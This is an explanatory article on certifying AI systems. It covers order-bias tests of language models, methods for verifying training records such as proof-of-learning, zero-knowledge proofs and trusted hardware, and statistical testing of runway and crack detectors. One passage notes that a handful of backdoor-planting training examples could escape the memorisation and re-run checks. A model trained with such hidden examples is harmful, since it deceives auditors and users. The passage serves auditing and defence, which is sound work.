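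Bena and colleagues tried the scheme on an application that assesses the security of cloud systems. One part of the application recommends which automated checks, called probes, to run. The researchers wanted to know whether the order in which the prompt listed the probes affected the recommendations, which it should not.

They used GPT-4.1 to generate 100 probe descriptions and corrected them by hand. For each trial, they selected n probes at random, shuffled them into two different orders and asked the model to choose the m most relevant from each list. The values of n ranged from 10 to 100, and those of m from 3 to 15. Every prompt ended with an instruction not to let the order influence the choice. If A₁ and A₂ are the two sets of recommendations, the score is:

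bias = 1 − |A₁ ∩ A₂| / m

A score of 0 means the two sets were identical, and 1 means they had nothing in common. If the model picks ten probes from each list and four appear in both sets, the bias is 0.6.

The researchers also varied the example in the prompt. Some prompts included a sample question whose answer was the first two items in a list, which might encourage the model to pick the first two as well. In other prompts, the sample answer was the last two items or a random two, and some prompts had no example. These four variants are the accepted behaviours on the map.

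The bottom row of the table is a calculation added here for comparison. If a program chose probes at random, each probe in its first set would appear in the second with probability m/n, so the program's expected bias would be 1 − m/n.

| Model | Average bias | Lists of 10 or 25 | Lists of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | 0.524 | 0.298 | 0.637 |
| Mistral Large (123 billion) | 0.640 | 0.393 | 0.764 |
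| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 0.661 | 0.362 | 0.810 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70 billion) | 0.761 | 0.586 | 0.848 |
| Random choice | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

DeepSeek-R1 was barely more consistent than chance. Gemma, the smallest of the four, did best, and Bena and colleagues note that a smaller model can be less biased in this way than larger ones. The examples in the prompt mattered less than the length of the list. Even for DeepSeek-R1, where the examples had the largest effect, the average bias was 0.786 when they favoured the first or last items and 0.735 for the other prompts.

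Bena and colleagues report that bias rises with longer lists and falls when the model selects more probes. Random choice follows the same pattern, so arithmetic explains part of the effect. It does not explain all of it, because Gemma's bias was about half that of random choice on short lists and nearly three quarters on long ones.

The score may not measure order bias specifically. The protocol has no step that submits the same list twice in the same order, so any ordinary variation in a model's answers would count as an effect of order. All 100 probes were also suitable for cloud systems, so a model asked for the best three may have had many equally good choices, and an inconsistent answer isn't necessarily a bad one. Submitting each list twice unchanged and subtracting the resulting variation would give a much better estimate of order bias.

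### A certificate with a bias of 0.640

Bena and colleagues use the application built on Mistral Large to show what a finished certificate might contain. The property it names is resilience to order bias, but the recorded bias is 0.640, which means that reordering the list replaced nearly two thirds of the recommendations on average.

The researchers can fairly answer that the scheme lets the authority set a maximum bias and refuse a certificate to any application above it. Their example shows what happens when no maximum is set and the laboratory only has to complete the measurement. The certificate also includes the evidence, so a buyer can read the 0.640 and decide whether it is acceptable.

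That helps a buyer who reads the evidence. But Bena and colleagues also want people to be able to use the label to search for a property across certificates for different applications. A search for resilience to order bias could return this application alongside one with a bias of 0.05. Stating a maximum in the label, such as "order bias below 0.1 on lists of up to 25 items", would prevent this confusion and follow the group's principle that a property should specify its test.

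### One secure file in ten

The scheme also allows an application to pass based on its best attempt. Another part of the security application writes deployment files for the probes. Bena and colleagues asked two models to generate ten files at each of four levels of prompt detail. A secure file had to restrict the probe's privileges, its access to files and the user account it ran under. The application passed if at least one of the ten files did all three.

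Qwen3-Coder produced ten secure files out of ten at every level. Code Llama, which is about two years older, produced four secure files at one level, one at another, and none at the remaining two, including the level with the most detailed prompt.

If each file has a probability q of being secure, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten passes is:

P(pass) = 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰

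This is about 65% for q = 0.1 and about 89% for q = 0.2, so a model that writes an insecure file four times out of five would usually receive the certificate.

In a similar test of readability, Bena and colleagues point out that developers commonly generate several answers and keep the best. The argument is reasonable if the real application does that too, with an automatic check that rejects insecure files. The certificate should then cover both the model and the checker. If the application uses the first file it gets, the relevant figure is the share of secure files, and Code Llama's 10% would be unacceptable.

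The scheme refused one application even on these generous terms. A third component of the system explains probe results to non-experts, and Bena and colleagues required at least one readable explanation out of five for each result. They measured readability with two formulas, one based on sentence and word length and the other on word familiarity. The explanations did well on length but used too many unfamiliar words, and the application failed at every level of prompt detail.

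### Keeping the evidence current

If the evidence is divided, the laboratory may not have to start again when a provider changes something. Anisetti and colleagues set out when old evidence can be reused after a system change. A minor code change in a non-critical part requires no new tests if behaviour stays the same. If behaviour changes, the laboratory repeats the tests on the affected parts. A newly discovered vulnerability requires additional tests, and a change to a critical part requires a new certification model and a full set of tests. The authority suspends the certificate during this work, and the new certificate keeps any earlier evidence that still applies.

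The method was evaluated on three systems of 36 to 41 small services each, using recorded response times and randomly generated code changes. In one setting, it detected 99% of changes, compared with 67% for an existing approach. However, these were conventional distributed systems, in which a change to one service may not affect the others.

Evidence about a neural network is hard to divide into independent parts. If a provider retrains its malware detector on the same data, the evidence about the data may still be valid. But retraining can change any of the weights, so the laboratory would have to repeat all its tests of the model and inspect the new training run.

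### When a stage is secret

Providers of language models differ in what they disclose. Bena and colleagues cite StarCoder2 as a model whose data, training process and structure are completely accessible, and GPT-4 as one whose pre-training outsiders can only guess at.

When a stage is secret, the laboratory can either leave it out of the certification model or judge it from the available documents alone. Leaving it out is at least honest, if the buyer notices the omission. If the provider wrote the documents, a laboratory that relies on them is mostly passing on the provider's own claims under an independent name, even though this may look more thorough than leaving the stage out.

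The published experiments do not show how well the scheme works on the early stages, because none of them examined pre-training and the only adaptation they varied was the examples in a prompt. The evidence came from the models' answers and the files the models wrote, which an assessor with black-box access could have collected without the four-part scheme.

Bena and colleagues accept that secrecy remains an obstacle. They plan a procedure for partial assessment and hope that methods for interpreting a model's internals will eventually supply some of the missing evidence. They also have good reason to keep the early stages in the scheme. In research they cite, adding a small fraction of safe examples to the adaptation data made a model significantly safer, so the choice of those examples is worth inspecting. But to rely on a provider's account of that choice, a laboratory needs a way to check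 that the training run used the documented data.

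## Checking how a model was trained

Most providers can supply some records of a training run. For example, a company that has trained a runway detector might give the laboratory the images, the training code, the random seeds, some checkpoints and the log. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* proposes organizing such records into four cards, covering the use case, the data, the model and its operation, to make them easier to audit. Finding out whether the records are true is harder than organizing them.

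### What ordinary records show

The most useful record of the data is a hash, a short string that a standard program computes from a file. Changing one pixel produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the provider gave the laboratory the hash before training began, the laboratory can later confirm that it has received the same images.

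An assessor who has the training code can look for particular steps, such as the adversarial training that the malware detector's developers left out. The random seeds let the assessor recreate the starting weights and the order of the images, and a checkpoint lets the assessor restart the run partway through. The log shows how the loss fell, so the assessor can ask about any sudden change.

But a dishonest provider could hash one set of images, train on another and write a false log to match the hash. The hash would be correct, but for a set the model wasn't trained on. ITEA's *Continuous certification for MLOps* describes a service that automatically collects data sets, parameters and test results from the provider's pipeline and passes them to a separate auditor. This helps against carelessness, but the provider still controls the pipeline, so an auditor who suspects fraud needs a test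 that false records would fail.

### Re-running part of the training

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) devised such a test in *Proof-of-Learning*, partly to settle disputes over who trained a stolen model. The trainer saves the weights every k steps. For each step, it records which examples it used, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the step size. It encrypts the record so that only the assessor can read it, signs it and publishes it with a date to prevent later changes. A trainer with private data can hold back the examples until the assessor asks for some, because the assessor can check those against the published hashes.

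The assessor first checks the starting weights. If the trainer claims to have drawn them at random, a statistical test can show whether they fit the stated distribution. In the experiments, one network failed this test after an average of seven training steps, and another failed after a single step. If the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own.

Next, the assessor loads a checkpoint Wₜ, repeats the following k steps with the recorded examples, and compares the result W′ₜ₊ₖ with the next checkpoint in the record:

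distance(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

The tolerance δ allows for the rounding differences that graphics chips introduce. Jia and colleagues measured these differences on a small image classifier trained for 78,000 steps, using a scale on which 1 is the distance between two independently trained models. The error was 0.001 when they repeated one step at a time, but 0.955 when they repeated the whole run with the same starting weights and order of images. An assessor who re-ran everything in one go would therefore get a model barely closer to the provider's than an independently trained one. Restarting from each checkpoint stops the errors from building up.

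Re-running every step would cost as much as the original training, so the assessor has to choose. If a share f of the steps is forged and the assessor re-runs n of them at random, the chance of finding a forgery is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For f = 1% and n = 300, this is about 95%. The length of the run hardly affects this figure, so a run of 78,000 steps could be checked with little computation by using only 300 of them.

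The difficulty is storage, because re-running a step requires the weights from just before it. Suppose the trainer saved only 200 checkpoints, one per pass through the data. If two of the 200 segments between checkpoints were forged, again 1%, the assessor would have to re-run 155 segments to have a 95% chance of finding at least one forged segment.

Checking random steps also works poorly against a forger who needs only one false step, such as a jump from an innocent-looking run to a model trained on something else. Checking 300 of 78,000 steps at random would find it about 0.4% of the time. Jia and colleagues instead propose re-running the steps with the largest weight changes in each pass, because such a jump tends to be large. A forger who knows this can divide the jump into many small ones, so a laboratory would do well to check some random steps as well as the largest.

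The tolerance is a more serious weakness, because a forger only has to get within δ of the recorded checkpoint and can do so without training honestly. Researchers later found ways to exploit this. Jia and colleagues had argued that forging a record would cost at least as much as training the model. That might deter a thief who wants to avoid the cost of training, but not a provider that used forbidden data and can afford a second run to hide it.

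The check also exposes a lot of training data. By Jia and colleagues' formula, an assessor who re-runs a random 1% of each pass would see, on average, 87% of the training set after 200 passes. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes using proof-of-learning to check that a developer trained on no other data, but notes that commercial concerns may make developers hesitate to reveal the record.

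### Looking for traces of the data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a stricter goal called proof-of-training-data. The provider must convince the assessor that the declared data produced the weights, and the check should catch any forgery that could be made with a feasible amount of computing power. They offer heuristics that work towards this goal but are not proven to meet it. The provider discloses its data, code, settings and checkpoints, and the assessor looks for signs that this record is false.

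Their first precaution takes the random seed out of the provider's control:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, the d's are the training examples and ∘ joins strings. The provider chooses r, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed s determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples. This rule makes it harder for a forger to craft examples that push the weights in a chosen direction at a particular step, because altering even one example changes the starting weights and the order of the whole run.

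The second tool relies on memorisation. A model tends to do better on examples it has just seen than on comparable ones it has not:

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

If the average held-out loss is 3.0 and the loss on example d is 2.8, then M is 0.2. M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d and then gradually fall. The assessor calculates M for a sample of examples and checks that the jumps occur at the checkpoints expected from the training record.

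Choi and colleagues tried this test on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and on published checkpoints of models with up to a billion parameters. The pattern disappeared when they made fake checkpoints by blending two real ones, and a 1% sample of the data was enough to show this. The test could also distinguish honestly reported training segments from ones in which the trainer had skipped 5% of the claimed examples.

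Undeclared data are harder to find because the assessor doesn't have the examples to test. The researchers secretly added computer code amounting to 5% of one segment, and the memorisation test did not detect it. However, the weights changed unusually far over that segment, and re-running the segment revealed the addition. A modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape both checks. So could a handful of examples that plant a backdoor, which may matter more for a safety certificate than a far larger number of harmless examples.

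The new tests add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, but re-running suspicious segments takes further computation and requires suitable hardware. The assessor also has to see the data and the weights. The method does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because nobody can hash those attempts in advance. Reinforcement learning is now an important part of how developers train language models.

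### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it did a computation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to particular data or weights. It then writes the computation as equations between whole numbers and proves that they hold. Anyone can check the proof, so the public need not rely on an assessor's word.

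Much of a neural network's computation consists of long sums, which a method called sumcheck can verify without adding up every term. Suppose the provider claims that the private values 1, 3, 4 and 10 add up to 18. The provider writes them as the values of g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3y + 4xy when x and y are each 0 or 1, then sends the verifier the line 5 + 8x, which gives the sum over y for each x. The verifier checks that the line's values at 0 and 1, which are 5 and 13, add up to 18.

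The verifier then picks a random x, say 7, where the line gives 61, and the provider must show that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 61. A second round deals with y in the same way and leaves a single value of g, which the verifier checks against the commitment. A provider who claimed a total of 19 would have to send a different line in the first round. Two different lines cross at most once, so a verifier picking at random from billions of numbers would almost certainly catch the lie by the end. Each round removes one variable, so 30 rounds are enough for a sum of about a billion terms.

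Checking these proofs takes seconds or less, but producing them is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the prover must account for every intermediate value and that AI chips are designed for a different kind of arithmetic. Adapting an existing model is easier to prove than training one from scratch. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers a common form of adaptation in which the provider keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small add-on.

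The figures in the table come from Xia and colleagues, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). The hardware differs, so the times are only roughly comparable. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Proving time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One step of ordinary training | Image classifier, 10.1 million parameters | 882 s | Liang and colleagues |
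| VeriLoRA | One step of training an add-on | 13 billion | 122–249 s for models of 3–13 billion | Xia and colleagues |
| zkLLMPoT | A score on 512 tokens that the assessor chose | 13 billion | 131 s | Liang and colleagues |
| Sable | A model's output, over 4,096 tokens | 32 billion | 92.5 s | Solberg |
| FlashProve | By default, one output token after up to 1,024 tokens | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 9 s on average, in batches of 24 | Solberg |

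Kaizen is the only system in the table that proves ordinary training of a whole network. At its speed, proving a run of 78,000 steps would take more than two years. VeriLoRA handles a model over a thousand times larger, and proving 1,000 steps at its slowest rate would take about 69 hours. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that needs 17 to 31 seconds per step and produces a final proof for the whole run, which a laptop can check in under a fifth of a second. But proving how a provider trained an add-on doesn't establish how somebody else trained the original model.

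Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by proving the model's test score instead. The provider commits to its weights, the assessor then chooses test texts, and the provider proves what score the committed model gets on them. This order prevents the provider from tuning the model to the test, which is useful for certification, but the proof does not show which data or training method produced the weights. The 131 seconds is a total calculated from measurements of separate operations on synthetic inputs, so a complete audit could take longer.

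Sable and FlashProve check inference by proving that a committed model produced a particular output. According to Solberg, Sable costs 41 to 50 times as much as running the model, or about 6 cents for a 4,096-token request. Sable is meant for models with public weights, because about 20,000 proofs would leak enough information to reveal private weights. FlashProve, from the AI company Anthropic, keeps the weights hidden. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a sample of a model's layers and reports a single run on a 70-billion-parameter model.

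Progress has been quick. *DiFR* (2025) cites an earlier system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Sable takes about a ninth of that time for a model more than twice as large, although it runs on newer hardware and does not hide the weights.

These proofs work with whole numbers, whereas language models normally use rounded decimals. Solberg therefore converts the model to a whole-number version, whose most likely next token matches the original's 86.3% of the time on a standard set of texts. This mismatch may be acceptable, since two other converted models scored within 1.7 percentage points of their originals on general knowledge and mathematics tests. But the proof covers only the whole-number version, which differs slightly from the original, so the laboratory should test that version and the provider should deploy it.

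*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical construction for proving that an output lies within a stated distance of the exact answer, even when both parties round their calculations. If the construction becomes practical for large networks, providers might not need to convert their models.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed-off area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to alter. The processor hashes the program and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip, producing a signed statement called an attestation. If the program also hashes the images it reads and the weights it writes, an assessor can confirm which data went into which model without seeing either. The same arrangement can show which model answered a customer's question.

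Trusted hardware needs much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof because the processor does the ordinary computation and only has to protect and sign it. The main limit on model size is the amount of protected memory available. According to a survey cited in *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), trusted hardware is ready to use today for running language models privately.

Only people who trust the manufacturer and the design of the sealed area can rely on an attestation, since anyone who extracted the signing key could sign false statements. The assessor also has to read the program, in case it loads a second set of images without hashing them. Conventional code review works here because people wrote the program. The provider must use the hardware from the start, because nobody can attest to a training run that has already finished on ordinary machines.

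### Tying the certificate to one set of weights

A certificate for "the runway detector, version 2" is only as reliable as the provider's version numbers. A commitment to the weights identifies the certified model exactly. The usual method is to split the weights into blocks, hash each block, then hash the results together in pairs until one hash remains, called the root. Changing any weight changes the root, so a provider that saves money by storing the weights less precisely will get a different root, even if it calls the result the same model.

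If the detector is installed in an aircraft, an inspector can compute the root from the installed file and compare it with the one in the certificate. A customer who uses a model over the internet never sees the file, so they need an inference proof or an attestation containing the same root as the certificate, or have to rely on weaker evidence such as statistical tests for a swapped model.

Ideally, the root would link two proofs, one that the declared data produced the weights and another that those weights produced the answer. *Toward Web 4.0* cites a finding that no existing work joins training and inference proofs like this. The figures in the table suggest why, since providers can now prove that a very large model produced an output, but not how the model was trained.

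Any update to the weights produces a new root, which the old certificate does not cover. Suppose the provider retrains its detector to handle one more airport. A proof of training could connect the old root to the new one and show that the provider used only the declared images, but the laboratory would still have to repeat its tests of the model. ITEA's service, which is meant for this situation, repeats automated checks as the records change, and a certificate is issued or revoked based on the results. This would suit a frequently updated model, if the authority accepts automated checks as sufficient evidence.

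The system's behaviour can also change while the root stays the same. A provider could rewrite a language model's instructions, or remove a filter on its answers, without changing the weights. A certificate for the whole application should therefore include hashes of the instructions and filters as well.

### Good records of bad data

Even a perfect proof of training shows only where a model's weights came from, but not whether the training data had gaps, such as a lack of images of snow-covered runways. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* argues that certification must check whether the data are representative as well as whether the model works. Aviation authorities set objectives for both data and learning.

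Cryptography can help answer some questions about the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a provider commits to its data and weights, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and later answers an auditor's questions about them without revealing either. An auditor could ask how many images have the label "snow" and get a provably correct count. But if the provider had labelled photographs of pale concrete as snow, the count would include them. Someone would have to look at the pictures to find the mistake, and an engineer would still have to decide how many of snow are enough.

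## What random tests can establish

A laboratory can test a runway detector by showing the finished model photographs and counting the mistakes, regardless of how the provider trained it. This requires only black-box access, and it can support a firm statistical claim about the model even if nobody understands how it works.

Such a claim is possible because the calculation depends on how the laboratory picks the test cases, not on the model's internals. Suppose the detector will miss the runway on a share p of the landings it faces in service. If the laboratory picks one of those landings at random, the chance of a miss is p, whether the detector has a thousand parameters or a trillion. Similarly, a pollster can estimate a party's share of the vote without knowing how anyone made up their mind.

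The laboratory must draw its test cases from the conditions of use, with each condition appearing as often as it does in service, and one draw must not affect the next. Statisticians call such cases independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Winter and colleagues explain that the development data and the data the model later receives should come from the same unchanging real-world process. Meeting this requirement is harder than the arithmetic that follows.

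### The zero-failure rule

A detector that fails on a share p of cases passes a single test with probability 1 − p, and passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The laboratory wants such a clean run to be unlikely for any detector that fails this often. If it accepts a risk α of passing one by luck, it needs:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of tests:

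n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

With α = 0.05, which statisticians call 95% confidence, the rule gives these figures:

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

For small p, the answer is close to 3/p, so ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests.

The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure. A detector that fails on exactly 0.1% of cases would pass all 2,995 tests about one time in twenty. A detector that passed does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how many of the detectors providers submit are bad.

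The rule can also reject a provider's good detector. A detector with a true failure rate of 0.01%, ten times better than required, would fail at least one of the 2,995 tests about a quarter of the time. The laboratory can reduce this risk by planning a longer test of about 4,740 cases, which lets it accept one failure and still rule out a failure rate of 0.1% at the same confidence. But it has to choose that plan in advance. If it extends the test only after seeing a failure, a bad detector gets a second chance to pass, and the confidence falls below 95%.

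Many models make mistakes too often for a zero-failure test, and the assessor wants to know how close the measured error rate is to the true one. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) gives a rule for this. It is the final report of MLEAP, a two-year project that Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. To be within ε of the true rate with probability 1 − δ, the laboratory needs:

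n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating the error rate to within one percentage point with 90% probability takes about 15,000 cases. (A footnote in the project's report gives almost 50,000, which does not fit the formula.) Estimating it to within 0.01 percentage points with 99% probability takes 265 million. The number grows with the square of the precision because the formula allows for any error rate, including 50%, where chance variation is greatest. By comparison, a model that makes no mistakes in 46,050 tests has a failure rate below 0.01% at 99% confidence.

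### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation authorities generally expect a catastrophic failure to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of t hours without one is e^(−λt), so showing with confidence 1 − α that the rate is no higher than λ requires t ≥ −ln α / λ hours without a failure. For λ = 10⁻⁹ and 95% confidence, this is about three billion hours, or 342,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years, and the count would start again after any change to the software.

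Two papers from 1993 made this argument about conventional software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that testing could not measure failure rates this low. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered an observer whose only evidence is the system's operating record. If the system has run for t hours without failure, the odds that it will run for another t hours without one are only about even. A year without failure is therefore reason to expect perhaps another year, which is far less than a billion hours.

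Using two detectors reduces the testing needed only if they can be assumed to fail independently. If they do, and each fails less than three times in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour less than once in a billion hours. Testing each detector to show that it meets its own limit would take about 100,000 hours, which is feasible. But fog might cause both to fail at once, and showing by testing that it does not would again take billions of hours, because the laboratory would have to look for joint failures. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to redundant software, and it seems at least as serious for two networks trained on similar images.

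A thousand computers that each simulate flight at a thousand times normal speed would complete three billion flight hours in about four months. But the result would apply to real flights only if the simulator produced every dangerous combination of weather, light and sensor faults as often as it really occurs, including combinations nobody has seen.

The limit therefore applies to conventional software too. Under DO-178C, however, developers of conventional software provide tracing, code review and coverage instead of a measured failure rate, which they cannot do for a trained network.

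### When the test cases are not a fair sample

A laboratory usually tests with the images it can get, and these may omit some real landing conditions. Suppose 2,995 photographs produce no failures but none of them shows snow. If 2% of real landings involve snow and the detector fails on half of those, its true failure rate is at least 1%, ten times the 0.1% that the laboratory thinks it has ruled out. More photographs from the same source would make the laboratory more confident without correcting the error. Photographing landings chosen at random from the flight schedule would be much better than choosing from an existing collection. The result would still not cover inputs an attacker crafted, because attackers do not pick at random.

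A sample can also go out of date. EASA's report distinguishes data drift, where the inputs change, from concept drift, where the correct output for a given input changes. A new camera that renders colours differently would cause data drift. Turning a runway into a taxiway would cause concept drift, because the same picture would now need a different answer. The test figure describes the period in which the laboratory took its sample, so either someone has to keep sampling after certification or the certificate needs an expiry date.

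Dependence between cases is easy to overlook because the sample looks large. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 2,995 frames in about 100 seconds, all of the same runway in the same weather. Suppose a laboratory takes 30 frames from each of 100 landings, and all the frames from one landing tend to succeed or fail together. It has 3,000 images but only about 100 independent tests, so it should count landings instead of images. If there are no failures, the test rules out failure rates above about 3%, not 0.1%. Even the number of landings may be too high a count if several of them are linked by weather or airport.

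A component can pass a random test even if it always fails on a rare subgroup of cases. Suppose, as before, that a detector always misses one airport's runway, and that this airport has one in every 2,000 landings. If the detector works everywhere else, its overall failure rate is 0.05%, and a certificate that puts the rate below 0.1% would be correct. A random sample of 2,995 landings would also have a 22% chance of including none at that airport. EASA's report acknowledges that a model with good average performance can still do poorly in some regions of its domain.

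The remedy is to test each subgroup separately, which requires many more landings. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence at each of 200 airports would take 599,000. Even then, if the detector really failed on 0.1% of landings at every airport, about ten of the 200 would pass by luck, so the laboratory would need to require a higher confidence level for each one. The laboratory can also test only the subgroups it has thought of, and it may overlook less obvious ones, such as wet concrete under a low sun.

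Finally, a test set provides weaker evidence each time it is reused. If a provider submits 20 independently trained detectors, each just bad enough to deserve rejection, the chance that at least one passes a test at 95% confidence is 64%. Reporting which images a detector missed weakens the evidence further, because the provider can correct those mistakes without fixing their cause.

Test images can also leak into training by accident. Developers often copy rare examples to give them more weight, and if they do this before dividing the data, copies of one photograph can end up in both the training and test sets. Winter and colleagues list this kind of faulty split as a common pitfall. An assessor who holds a fresh test set, uses it once and reports only the result avoids most of these problems, but needs another set for the next assessment.

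### Bounds calculated from the training data

Since test data are expensive, it would be convenient to use the training data instead. The difficulty is that training adjusted the weights to suit those very examples, so a low error on them may only mean that the model has memorised them. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse the model can be on new cases from the same source. Leaving out constants, most bounds have this form and hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

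gap ≤ √((complexity + ln(1/δ)) / n)

The gap is the average loss on new cases minus the average loss on the training set, and n is the number of training examples. Complexity measures how many different rules this type of model could have learned. The formula includes complexity because a very flexible model can fit almost any set of examples, so a good fit is weak evidence that the model has found a rule that holds for new cases.

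The crudest way to measure complexity is to count the possible models. A network with 424,810 parameters of 32 bits each takes about 13.6 million bits to specify. With 60,000 training images, a standard bound based on that count limits the gap in error rate to about 890 percentage points. No error rate can exceed 100%, so the bound is true but rules nothing out. Researchers call such bounds vacuous.

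Better bounds use subtler measures, such as how well the type of model can fit random labels, how far training moved the weights from a distribution chosen beforehand, or how much changing one training example changes the result. The MLEAP team tried some of these bounds on six networks that sort small greyscale photographs of clothing into ten categories, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They wanted an average loss below 1, compared with 2.3 for a model that gives all ten categories equal probability.

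The bounds ranged from 1.8 to 62,218 before training, when they had to rely on cautious assumptions about the weights, and from 1.2 to 147 after training, when they used the actual weights. The measured gap was at most 0.4. All six networks did well on new images, but none of the bounds was tight enough to show this.

The team then designed a smaller network, with 424,810 parameters, to bring the bounds down. One bound fell from 14.4 to 0.8. Added to a training loss of about 0.2, this puts the loss on new images below 1. A loss of 1 corresponds to giving the right category a probability of about 37%. Another bound fell to 0.54, but it assumes a simple bowl-shaped loss function, which neural networks do not have. The improved guarantee is still weak, and accuracy on the test images dropped from 91% to 89%.

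Adding training data should also tighten a bound, because n appears in the denominator. The team generated extra images by rotating and shifting the originals. Test loss improved until the training set reached 100,000 images and then got worse, although a bound that counted all the images would have kept tightening. The team thinks test loss got worse because the altered images outnumbered the originals, so the training set no longer resembled the test set.

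Results were mixed on the project's aviation systems, which transcribe air traffic control speech, look for damage on aircraft and help drones avoid collisions. *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary (Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues), reports that the bounds can be precise for moderately sized networks but are inconclusive for deep ones. The full report ends up relying on "a bundle of clues", including error analysis, simulation and checks for memorisation.

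At present, generalisation bounds are less useful to an assessor than a plain random test. Many of them require the model's weights, and some also require details of the training run, while a random test requires neither. By the formula for measured error rates, 10,000 test images are enough to estimate a model's accuracy to within 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, provided that nobody used those images to choose the model. Like the test, the bounds assume that the data represent the conditions of use, so they don't help when that assumption fails.

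### Conformal prediction

A failure rate describes the model as a whole, but a pilot or flight computer may need a measure of how reliable a single answer is. Conformal prediction puts a margin around each answer that contains the true value with a chosen probability. Like random testing, it works with any model without access to its internals.

Suppose a network estimates the distance to the runway from a photograph. The laboratory tries it on nine photographs that played no part in training, measures the true distances, and lists the errors from smallest to largest:

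4, 7, 9, 12, 15, 18, 22, 30 and 55 metres

To cover 80% of cases, the method takes the eighth-smallest of the nine errors, 30 metres, as the margin on either side of every future estimate. If the network then reports 900 metres, the range is 870 to 930. If the next photograph comes from the same source as the nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten errors are ranked from smallest to largest. The probability that it falls in the first eight places, and so is no greater than 30 metres, is therefore 8/10.

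In general, with n photographs and a target coverage of 1 − α, the laboratory uses the error with this rank:

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For 90% coverage, k is 9 and the margin is 55 metres. For 95%, k is 10, but there is no tenth error, so the margin must be infinite. The laboratory would need at least 19 photographs to get a finite margin at that level. The guarantee holds even for a bad network, but large errors produce wide margins, and an estimate of 900 metres with a margin of 800 is too imprecise for landing an aircraft.

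The guarantee is an average over cases. If nine landings in ten are by day, a margin that covers 95% of daytime landings and 45% of night landings has 90% coverage overall, because 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90. A pilot who relied on the 90% figure when landing at night would be badly misinformed. The laboratory can calculate a separate margin for night landings from night photographs, but it is hard to find enough cases for every subgroup that matters. It cannot calculate a separate margin for each individual photograph, because it will see each one only once.

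The 80% in the example is also an average over the sets of nine photographs that the laboratory could have picked. There is about a 7% chance that it picked an unlucky set and the 30-metre margin covers less than 60% of future cases. With 1,000 photographs, the true coverage would nearly always be within three or four percentage points of 80%.

EASA's report recommends conformal prediction as one of several checks and adds that it is not enough by itself to assess how well a model generalises. That seems right, because if the camera or the weather changes, the old ranking of errors no longer applies to the new ones, and the stated coverage may be wrong without any sign in the output.

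### TÜV AUSTRIA's audit catalogue

TÜV AUSTRIA has built a commercial certification scheme around random testing. Development of its audit catalogue began in 2019, and the company has since used it on several systems already in production. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the catalogue's three parts, which cover secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. The functional part is based on what the paper calls functional trustworthiness, which requires a precise statistical definition of the application domain, minimum performance requirements based on risk, and a statistical test of those requirements on independent samples from the domain.

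Suppose a factory wants a certificate for a camera system that looks for cracks in metal castings. The domain might be all castings of four named types from one production line, photographed by one model of camera, in the proportions the line produces. It has to be this specific because nobody could draw a random sample from "castings" in general. The minimum requirement might be that the system misses fewer than 1% of cracked castings, with a separate limit on false alarms. By the zero-failure rule, the auditor would need to test the system on 299 cracked castings, and it would have to catch them all. If one casting in a hundred is cracked, someone would have to examine about 30,000 castings to find that many.

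A stricter requirement soon becomes impractical. If a missed crack could injure someone and the limit were 0.1%, the auditor would need about 300,000 castings. The 2021 version of the catalogue sorts applications into four levels of criticality but covers only low-risk ones. Winter and colleagues attribute this restriction mainly to industrial demand, but the sample sizes needed for stricter limits also support it.

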